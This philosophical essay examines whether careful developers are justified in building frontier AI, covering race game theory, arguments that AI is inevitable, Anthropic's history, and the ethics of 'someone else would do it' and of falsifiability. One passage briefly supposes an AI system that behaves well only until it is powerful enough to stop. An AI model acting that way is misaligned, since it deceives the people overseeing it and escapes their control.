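The inequality does not specify the value of *a*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much danger a race could create.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. Skill mostly determines who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

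Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the chance that the AI is safe. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it takes the extra risk for nothing. The gain and loss balance when precautions equal μ/(*e* × *n*), capped at complete safety. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions, because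 each team is less likely to win without the extra risk and so has less to lose by taking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know only their own capability and where they know everyone's. Putting maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
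| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. More information also raises the risk, or at least doesn't lower it, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can keep its precautions if it is far ahead but has to cut them if the runner-up is close.

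Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When enmity is moderate and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

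These percentages come from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. They are still a problem for the argument from participation, because the teams in the model differ only in ability and circumstances, and none is careful by nature. A new company that means well would face the same pressure as the rest, and would either give in, bringing its own risk close to that of its rivals, or hold out and win less often. The argument works only if a developer can resist the pressure and still stay near the front.

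A defender could reply that the model treats precautions purely as a handicap. If hospitals and banks prefer to buy from the company with the more reliable AI system, safety earns money, which gives companies a reason to join a race to the top. This seems plausible for faults that customers notice, such as invented facts or leaked data. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop, because buyers wouldn't see the difference until too late.

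The fears in OpenAI's early emails correspond closely to enmity (*e*). Musk worried that DeepMind would succeed and then rule the world, so he would have considered even a technically safe AI from DeepMind a bad outcome. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and in most situations they prefer merging teams to adding new ones. Founding a rival laboratory out of distrust of the existing ones does roughly the opposite.

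### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, makes the most uncompromising case for inevitability. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. It argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

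They support this with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies have converged as well. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés found irrigation, currency, a monarchy and cities on a grid, in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

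The essay addresses two of the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but it could burn coal and gas instead, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. The world does seem to have declined human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that nobody can suppress a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, though people may be able to delay or regulate it.

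The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, since Gray would have given us the telephone without Bell. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so we can't learn from its history what would have happened if governments had tried. Frontier AI also requires billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, which are much easier to keep track of than two inventors working with wire.

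The concession about delay matters even more here, because the argument from participation is about risk, and risk depends on when AI arrives as well as whether it does. If staying out would delay powerful AI by five years, safety researchers would have five more years to prepare, and "it was coming anyway" would leave out the added risk of having it come sooner.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*, which compares it to the doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He thinks societies can pass up even very useful technologies, as the Aztecs did when they put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He also argues that the AI boom depended on particular decisions. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been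 more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, according to Drago, most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed.

Drago calls Mechanize's position "unfalsifiable" because its defenders can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology people don't develop must not have. This is a good objection to judging a technology's advantages only after seeing whether people developed it. Mechanize could meet the objection by listing in advance which technologies are decisive, and its prediction that nearly all jobs will be automated is at least a start. Drago is also criticizing a general theory of history, while Anthropic's claim is narrower and requires only that today's other developers would continue without Anthropic.

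He is less convincing when he says that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. The essay does end with an advertisement for software engineers, but Barnett and colleagues want to speed up something they expect to happen anyway, which is not contradictory. Their confidence that faster is better is much less well supported. Even a self-described "technodeterminist", replying in the newsletter *Water Above the Ocean*, complained that they defended their optimism about the automated world with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no argument.

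Fisher and Severini suggest in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly subjective disagreements about how technology changes, rather than disputes over material facts. That seems right about the dispute over Aztec wheels, since both sides can find plenty of historical examples. Whether Google would have built a ChatGPT in 2023 without OpenAI is a more ordinary factual question, even if nobody can rerun events to check.

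People who believe an outcome is inevitable can also help make it so. If the front rows stand up at a seated concert, everyone behind them has to stand to see. Each person can truthfully say that sitting down again wouldn't make anybody else sit, but the crowd as a whole had a choice. When Altman decided in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not exist. All three are now part of the reason for thinking that AI is coming regardless.

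The inequality shows how much depends on this premise, because it assumed that somebody is certain to build the decisive system. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that nobody does if the careful developer stays out, but that somebody certainly will if it takes part. In the example, the risk from staying out falls from 20% to 18%, and the limit on *a* falls from 2.5 points to 0.5. At a 12.5% chance the limit is zero, and at any higher chance taking part increases the risk even if it doesn't speed anyone up at all. (This counts only the danger. A person who expects great benefits from AI would also count the loss of those benefits.)

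One company's withdrawal would be very unlikely to have that effect in 2026, when several rich companies and at least two countries are in the race. The question was much more open in 2015, or in 2019, when few people thought large language models were worth much money. The inevitability premise may therefore be true of a decision to stay in the race today but not of the original decisions to enter it.

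A company that blames poor coordination for its decision to build frontier AI should support rules that bind every developer, and outsiders can check whether it does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test the most capable models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and that the US government have the power to block their release. Such a law would make the claim that "somebody less careful will do it" less true, but it wouldn't settle whether careful developers should have joined the race before the law existed.

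### Whether rivals followed

Rivals have followed Anthropic's example most clearly on written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and its staff promoted the idea to officials in the United States and Britain. Before that autumn's AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading companies to describe their own such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published theirs.

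The order of events fits a race to the top, but the companies may have been responding to a government that was about to host them rather than to a competitor. Perhaps the government would never have asked without Anthropic's example, in which case Anthropic deserves some of the credit for both the request and the companies' response. We would need to know what OpenAI and Google DeepMind were planning before September 2023 to work out how much credit.

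Even if Anthropic caused all of it, *s* measures the reduction in danger, not the number of policies. A policy reduces danger only if it changes what a company would have done, for example by making it postpone a release. Critics with a background in risk management said at the time that these policies left out basic parts of established practice in other industries. If they were right, rivals may have copied a weak standard, which can do harm if legislators mistake it for an adequate one.

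Anthropic's influence on legislation is similarly mixed. In 2024 it declined to support the original version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state penalise developers for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. The company preferred to hold developers responsible afterwards and gave cautious support only after legislators amended the bill, which the governor then vetoed. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were still too unclear for detailed rules, so Anthropic concentrated on laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. It helped pass one in California in 2025 and supported others in New York and Illinois.

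Amodei now says the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and that it has been "encouraging to see our peers come around" to positions Anthropic has held for years. This is his account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't separate that influence from other things that might have changed his competitors' minds, such as AI systems becoming visibly better at breaking into computers.

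Rivals copy more than safety policies from safety-minded groups. The best-documented example is probably the very large language model.

### Whether careful developers sped up the race

Amodei had joined OpenAI partly to work on safety, and in 2019 he led the team that built GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about the company, he argued that OpenAI should make its next model as large as possible, as fast as possible, but should not release it immediately. He reasoned that a long lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up. That next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, and Amodei wanted to train it on 10,000 of the best chips available, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. In early 2020 he and several future founders of Anthropic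 also published the "scaling laws", which describe how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size.

The lead didn't give him the time he wanted. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently against his wishes. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Facebook asked their managers to do the same. The heads of the largest companies were slower to react. Google had invented the transformer, but its leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computers for one giant model, and reconsidered only when ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022. Chinese companies and investors also didn't spend heavily until after ChatGPT came out.

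Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its unusual donors, beliefs and chief executive, would have pushed so hard so early. Critics in the AI safety community have used her reporting to argue that Anthropic's founders caused the race they later said they had to join. These critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, so they think *a* in the inequality was large.

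This evidence conflicts with the claim by Barnett and colleagues that large language models arrived almost as soon as the computing power did, though both can be partly right. The chips and the transformer made something like GPT-4 possible, but they were not enough on their own, since Google had both and held back. Still, Google's hesitation until 2022 doesn't show that it would have hesitated until 2030. Its researchers were already asking for bigger models, and computers were getting cheaper every year.

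Besides arguing that someone else would have done it, defenders of the early scaling argue that waiting would have made later progress more abrupt. Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has described a worry there about "hardware overhang". If AI developers had held back for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever finally trained a large model could have scaled it up enormously within months, leaving society no time to adjust. Starting early, with weaker chips, would spread the same progress over more years and give safety researchers real systems to study. In hindsight Christiano thought the effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed the extra safety research people would have done had AI advanced more slowly.

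This reply wrongly treats the supply of chips as fixed. When OpenAI needed more computing power, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips. Buying up spare hardware to keep it from piling up gives manufacturers a reason to produce more. A company that wanted to go fast for purely commercial reasons could also make the same argument. The argument may still be right, but it doesn't show which companies are careful.

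The evidence that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development while at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 is fairly strong, but the evidence about Anthropic itself is more mixed. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and wrote that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It put Claude on the market once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It also said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. Anthropic probably gave something up by holding Claude back, because releasing it in the summer of 2022 might have started the AI boom.

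Anthropic soon began to compete more openly. In 2023 it told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and would need to spend about a billion dollars within 18 months. That July it released a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In October 2024 it was early to release an AI that could operate a computer by itself, though it worked rather badly. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept that none of these products was a major advance on the state of the art, and that the company has been less reckless with its releases than OpenAI. They reply that "less reckless" is a poor standard. But it is the right standard for the argument's second premise, which requires only that the developer be more careful than its replacement. Being more careful isn't sufficient to justify building frontier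 AI, however, when the developer also speeds up the race.

One of Anthropic's first investors has said that the founders would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms. If that is true, his investment added little to the race. This extends the argument from participation from running a lab to funding one. When a critic asked him whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the faster development, he agreed that the question was open and said he disliked not knowing whether the net effect was good or bad.

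## Whether "someone else would do it" justifies taking part

Taking part could be wrong even if that investor was right that somebody else would have put the same money into Anthropic, and even if a less careful company would soon be doing Anthropic's work if it closed tomorrow. Few of us would excuse a bicycle thief because another thief was about to take the same bicycle. We might think better of him if the other thief would also have beaten up the owner, and a careful AI developer claims to be in roughly the first thief's position.

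Philosophers argued about this excuse in the 1970s, often with weapons research as their example.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known case in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job, and his wife is under strain from supporting them all. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

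Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. By that standard George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians reached this answer too easily. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, separates two complaints. The first is about "negative responsibility", the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If George refuses and the keener man invents a deadlier gas, a utilitarian counts the gas against George. The second is about integrity, or living by the commitments that make us who we are. A utilitarian would have George drop his opposition to these weapons merely because a keener man would otherwise take the job.

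Williams left open that it may sometimes be right to do something bad to prevent something worse. In his companion case, a traveller in South America called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one himself. Williams allowed that perhaps Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious. His cases give us reason to doubt that "a worse person would do it" settles the matter, but they don't prove that George must refuse.

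Someone who opposes frontier AI and gets a job offer from an AI company is in nearly George's position, because there is one post and somebody will fill it. But George would do good by working slowly, whereas people who join AI companies for the sake of safety usually mean to work hard on something the company might otherwise neglect. They are more like a chemist who joins the laboratory to develop antidotes. The complaint about integrity doesn't apply to employees who sincerely believe in the company's mission, because they give up no commitment by joining.

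A company's position is much less like George's. He would take a job that would otherwise go to a zealot, but Google kept building AI after OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI kept building it after Anthropic was founded. A closer comparison would be George founding a second weapons laboratory because he would run it more responsibly. He would have to keep up with the first laboratory to have any influence on it, so he could not justify taking part by saying he would work more slowly.

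### Glover's side effects

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse two years later in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). Unlike Williams, Glover thinks consequences decide what is right. He finds "if I don't do it, someone else will" very hard to refute on those terms, but he thinks people who use it tend to leave out many of the consequences.

Glover's weapons scientist could do useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change what his colleagues consider respectable, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls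 "spirals". In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells makes others more likely to sell.

Glover also considers harms too small for anyone to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They return a week later but have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers still have no lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. This "principle of divisibility" applies where harm is a matter of degree. It doesn't apply to an election, where a vote that neither makes nor breaks a tie has no effect on who wins.

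Glover accepts the excuse if the side effects still don't outweigh the case for taking part. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks a person who refuses for that reason may be protecting his own moral purity in a way that leaves other people worse off.

For an individual AI researcher, the most important consideration is probably what else they could do, because a university or a government may badly need the same skills. Each employee's share of the company's effect also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company of 5,000 people raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That is 80 million deaths in expectation, or 16,000 per employee, which is too large a share to dismiss. But if the company lowers the risk by one point, each employee can claim 16,000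 lives saved, so dividing the total illustrates how much is at stake per person but can't establish whether the work does harm or good.

The spirals matter more for a company. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* notes that Williams set aside the effect of George's example on others because George's situation is relatively private. Founding an AI company is more public, and each new company that raises billions of dollars gives investors and governments another reason to think the race is worth entering.

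### Complicity and consent

Glover's reasoning leaves out most people's belief that someone who takes part in a wrong shares in it even if others would have taken their place. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. If building superintelligence now wrongs everyone it endangers, then the people building it share in that wrong, however many others would take their jobs.

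A defender can reply that whether taking part is justified depends on what a person contributes. An army doctor in an unjust war helps the army fight, but few people would call her a war criminal. The comparison fits some safety researchers, but it is also awkward for them. Army doctors send soldiers back to the front, and the training methods that made chatbots better behaved also made them easier to sell.

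Some insiders accept much of this criticism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, for Anthropic in November 2025, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thinks frontier AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

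If the risk is coming anyway, the people exposed to it would presumably prefer it to be smaller, which seems to weaken the objection that they never consented to it. Jim's case illustrates this best. In the passage reproduced in Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, the condemned men understand the situation and beg him to accept the captain's offer. Their wishes surely count for something, even though nobody consented to the captain's threat.

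Humanity hasn't begged any company to build AI, so a developer has to guess what people would want. It might reasonably guess that they'd prefer a 10% risk to a 20% risk. But they might prefer that neither company build it, an option the villagers didn't have. The villagers could also see the rifles, whereas the public hears that AI is inevitable largely from the people building it. A developer that relies on imagined consent should at least tell people plainly what the risks are and help them get the safer option if they want it.

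### An excuse for arms dealers

In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026), David Bau, a firm supporter of Anthropic, admits that its case for building AI rather than leaving the job to someone less careful has always sounded a little odd to him, even "convenient." Glover had the same worry about his weapons scientist. He wrote that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the South African police, so an argument that excuses the scientist seems to excuse the killer and the torturer too.

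Much depends on what is meant by "someone else would do it." An arms dealer who says that a competitor would sell the same rifles to the same militia claims only that he makes no difference. The argument for taking part in AI development requires a developer to make things better. Most arms dealers can't claim that, but a drug dealer who tests his heroin for fentanyl could, because his customers are probably less likely to die than if they bought from another dealer.

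Before accepting his excuse, we would want to know whether he was also recruiting new customers and whether he would support a clinic that would put him out of business. We would likewise ask whether a careful AI developer is speeding up the race and whether it would support laws that bind every company. These conditions keep the excuse from covering everybody, and a developer can't meet them just by pointing to a rival.

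Glover ended his essay with the half-joking suggestion that when the excuse is valid, it may sometimes be better not to say so publicly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) warns that people would then use bad versions of the same argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. AI developers have published their version, and anyone can use it. Musk's statement that he could only be a spectator or a participant, for example, required no evidence that he was more careful than anybody else. Still, a company that kept its reasoning secret would have even less claim to public trust.

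### When every developer reasons this way

Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a principle can be collectively self-defeating, meaning that if everyone follows it, they all do worse by its own standard than if nobody had. For example, each fisherman on an overfished sea may do better by trying to catch more, but if all of them try, they all catch less. The argument for taking part in AI development could fail in the same way, if each developer joins the race to make it safer but the number of developers joining makes it more dangerous.

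The argument depends on a developer being more careful than its rivals, which can't be true of every developer at once. But Anthropic and OpenAI can each sincerely believe it is the more careful one, and that belief is enough to keep them racing.

A developer could fairly reply that one fisherman who stays in harbour doesn't save the fish, and that only an agreement would. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that agreement may be easier than the usual comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma would suggest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He gives an example with two countries in which racing isn't always the better choice. The table shows the risk of extinction from one country's point of view.

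| | The rival rushes | The rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| We rush | 50% if we finish first, 60% if they do | 50% |
| We go slowly | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is going to rush, we have a reason to rush too. But if the rival goes slowly, rushing cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 50%, so it makes sense only if we value a world run by us at more than 1.8 times a world with shared power (90 ÷ 50 = 1.8). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they don't trust one another.

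In a stag hunt, telling everyone that rivals will never stop makes those rivals less likely to stop. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real race is a stag hunt, since some participants may not believe in the danger and would rush ahead whatever others did.

### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Some critics go further and argue that a developer should treat its choice as the choice of everyone who reasons the same way. For example, a voter knows that her single vote will almost certainly change nothing, but she will probably vote if she imagines deciding for the thousands of people who may be thinking the same thing for the same reasons. Functional decision theory (FDT) makes this a general rule, under which an agent should choose as if deciding the result of a way of reasoning, wherever that reasoning takes place.

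Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has conceded that this is "a fair criticism from the FDT perspective" of his investments in AI companies. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He defends it partly by arguing that his investments pay off most when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs the money. But he notes that Dustin Moskovitz, another early backer of Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute have had similar policies. If several safety-minded funders each reason that the others would invest anyway, they are making something close to a single decision.

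Glover had considered an older form of this argument, the question "what if everyone did that?" He thought it failed because the answer depends on how we describe "that". If we include the fact that others will act regardless, we reach the same answer as if we had asked what our own act would cause. If we leave that fact out, acting on the answer can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and its armed neighbours might then destroy it.

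Carlsmith's reply to the FDT version is similar. Some developers, and some who might join them, apparently intend to build frontier AI whatever anyone else does. They don't share the careful developer's reasoning, so its decision doesn't determine theirs. Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, also suspects that people's reasons differ so much that almost nobody's decisions are linked in the way the argument requires. He declined for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought dangerous, or become biased in the company's favour.

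This reply is strong against the idea that Anthropic's withdrawal would amount to withdrawal by SpaceXAI or DeepSeek. It is weaker for the people who founded and funded the early safety-minded companies, who read the same arguments, had many friends in common and often gave the same reasons. People in a small community notice and copy one another's choices, so the problem doesn't depend on an exotic decision theory.

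### What people who joined have said

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He doesn't think that cures and economic growth currently justify the risk. He also warns that there are bad versions of the "somebody else" argument, such as one that adds a desire "to be part of the action".

His case for Anthropic is that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't easily do, such as demonstrating alarming behaviour in the newest models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks the company does more good than harm, but is "less sure than I'd like to be". He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that one should also imagine what the company's staff would be doing instead. He distrusts any version of the case in which Anthropic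 does the right thing even when that would cripple its business.

He also thinks some people could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. He accepts that a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever an institution is already doing, good or bad, but a particular job may push the other way. His own job is to help design Claude's character and values. This is a better position than George's, because George could only counter the harm by doing his work badly.

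One reader complained that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and asked why Carlsmith didn't become a lobbyist or diplomat and work for a treaty. That is a good question by Glover's standard, and Carlsmith doesn't really answer it. He says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking.

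Carlsmith argues that working on the inside is compatible with supporting restraint, partly because companies can share credible evidence of danger. Glover, by contrast, expected that a scientist who took the weapons job would lose his credibility as a critic. The discussion below Carlsmith's essay gives Glover some support, as one participant reported that people very commonly assume AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business.

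Readers also asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic when his work might one day show that a model was unsafe to release. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to take the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for personal reasons such as security and helping his family. He also decided to keep reconsidering. To guard against drifting, another employee, who joined in 2021, wrote down in advance what would make them quit. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's safety policy. The employee also ruled out counting pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

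### Stopping alone

Even people who think the race is a mistake often doubt that one company could do much by leaving it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in an interview quoted by one of Carlsmith's readers. He would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether the model was dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. Announcing one might shock governments into regulating or persuade other companies to stop, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on.

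Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can stop alone. If it is ahead, it can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, but only while the lead lasts. It can also drop out altogether and give its safety research away, though whoever remains in the race will still be dangerous. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Anthropic emphasizes stopping together with other developers. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a 2026 statement in which the company says the world should have the option of a pause and promises to help build systems for verifying that other developers have stopped.

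Critics reply that the shock would be enormous if a company shut down a business worth billions because it might cause human extinction. No company has ever done this, so nobody knows whether they are right. Individuals have refused to take part, but they can't measure the effect either. One machine-learning researcher who stopped advancing AI about ten years ago has wondered how much difference it made. Several of the researcher's ideas were years ahead of the field, but they might have led to nothing in practice.

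Saying that a company matters a great deal while it stays is also in tension with saying that its departure would hardly matter. If rivals and legislators pay as much attention to Anthropic's safety policies as its case for participating assumes, they would presumably notice if it shut down and explained why. Anthropic could still be right that it has more influence by staying, since a company that shuts down can make its point only once. But it would have to argue for that separately, because "someone else would do it" does not show that staying gives it more influence.

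## What it means to call a justification hard to falsify

A company that expects to have more influence by staying in the AI race than by leaving it is making a comparison that nobody can check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had left. Much of the case for building frontier AI rests on comparisons like this, and critics suspect that nothing that could happen would count against the case. Philosophers have made the same complaint about other beliefs for about a century, and their disputes help show when the complaint is justified.

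### Theories that explain everything

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Karl Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where he had helped the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children. Adler believed that feelings of inferiority drive much of what people do. When Popper told him about a case that didn't seem to fit this theory, Adler used the theory to explain it at once, without having seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted the new case as part of that experience.

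Adler counted the case as support for his theory, but the case showed only that he could describe it in the theory's terms. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime while the rescuer needed to prove that he dared to help. If the theory fits opposite acts equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

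Einstein's theory of gravity, unlike Adler's theory, made a prediction that could have turned out false. It implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. If they did not, the theory would be wrong. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, by photographing those stars and comparing the picture with one of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919.

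Popper concluded that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. Anyone can find confirmations of almost any theory, so he counted only those that came from a prediction that might well have failed. He also held that testability comes in degrees, which is one reason to call a justification "hard to falsify" rather than "unfalsifiable".

In principle, a single perpetual-motion machine would refute the law of conservation of energy, but in practice a physicist who heard about one would first suspect a faulty measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that one contrary observation is never enough in practice, but he insisted that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Otherwise its supporters can find fault with any contrary observation after it appears.

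### The invisible gardener

The philosopher Antony Flew applied a similar test to religion in *Theology and Falsification* (1950), with a story about two explorers. They come upon a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One thinks a gardener must look after it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody. They put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer decides that the gardener is invisible, has no scent, makes no sound and can't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

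Each of these qualifications does little harm alone, since an invisible gardener whom dogs could smell would still be a definite sort of gardener. Together they leave the claim empty, which Flew called "death by a thousand qualifications". He reasoned that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a statement that rules nothing out doesn't assert anything. He therefore asked believers what would have to happen for them to give up their belief in God's love or existence.

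A chief executive might say that AI will benefit humanity. If unemployment rises, he can explain that he meant in the long run. If poor countries benefit little, he can say they will benefit more once their governments adapt. After a serious accident, he can say things would have been worse without his company. Each of these answers could be true. But if he always has another one ready, his original statement is compatible with every possible future, and we learn nothing about the future by believing it.

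R. M. Hare replied to Flew that religious statements express a basic attitude to life, which he called a "blik", and don't state facts. A company could likewise say that its mission expresses an aspiration. This works for the mission, because an aim can't be true or false, but not for the justification. People who face a danger want to know whether the work will achieve the aim, which is a question of fact.

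### Protecting a central claim

Scientists also protect their claims from contrary evidence, and they are often right to. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1968) summed up Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as specifying exactly when one would give up a position. Lakatos thought good scientists were more stubborn than that, and he used an imaginary planet to illustrate this in his lectures.

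An astronomer finds that a planet strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. He keeps Newton's laws and suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling it off course, then builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When he finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unknown planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite doesn't detect one, he may blame its instruments. Lakatos called Newton's laws the "hard core" of this research and the guesses about planets, clouds and instruments its "protective belt". When a prediction fails, scientists change the protective belt and keep the hard core.

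This looks rather like the believer and his gardener, but each of the astronomer's guesses gives him somewhere new to look, while the believer's guesses remove ways to detect the gardener. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its new versions keep predicting new things and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its new assumptions only explain away failures after the event.

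The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes two of his real examples, Halley's comet and Marxism. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where the comet would return, and it did. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When it broke out in Russia instead, they came up with an explanation afterwards. But evidence for a theory can take a long time to arrive. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly as the earth goes round the sun, and astronomers first detected the shift in 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

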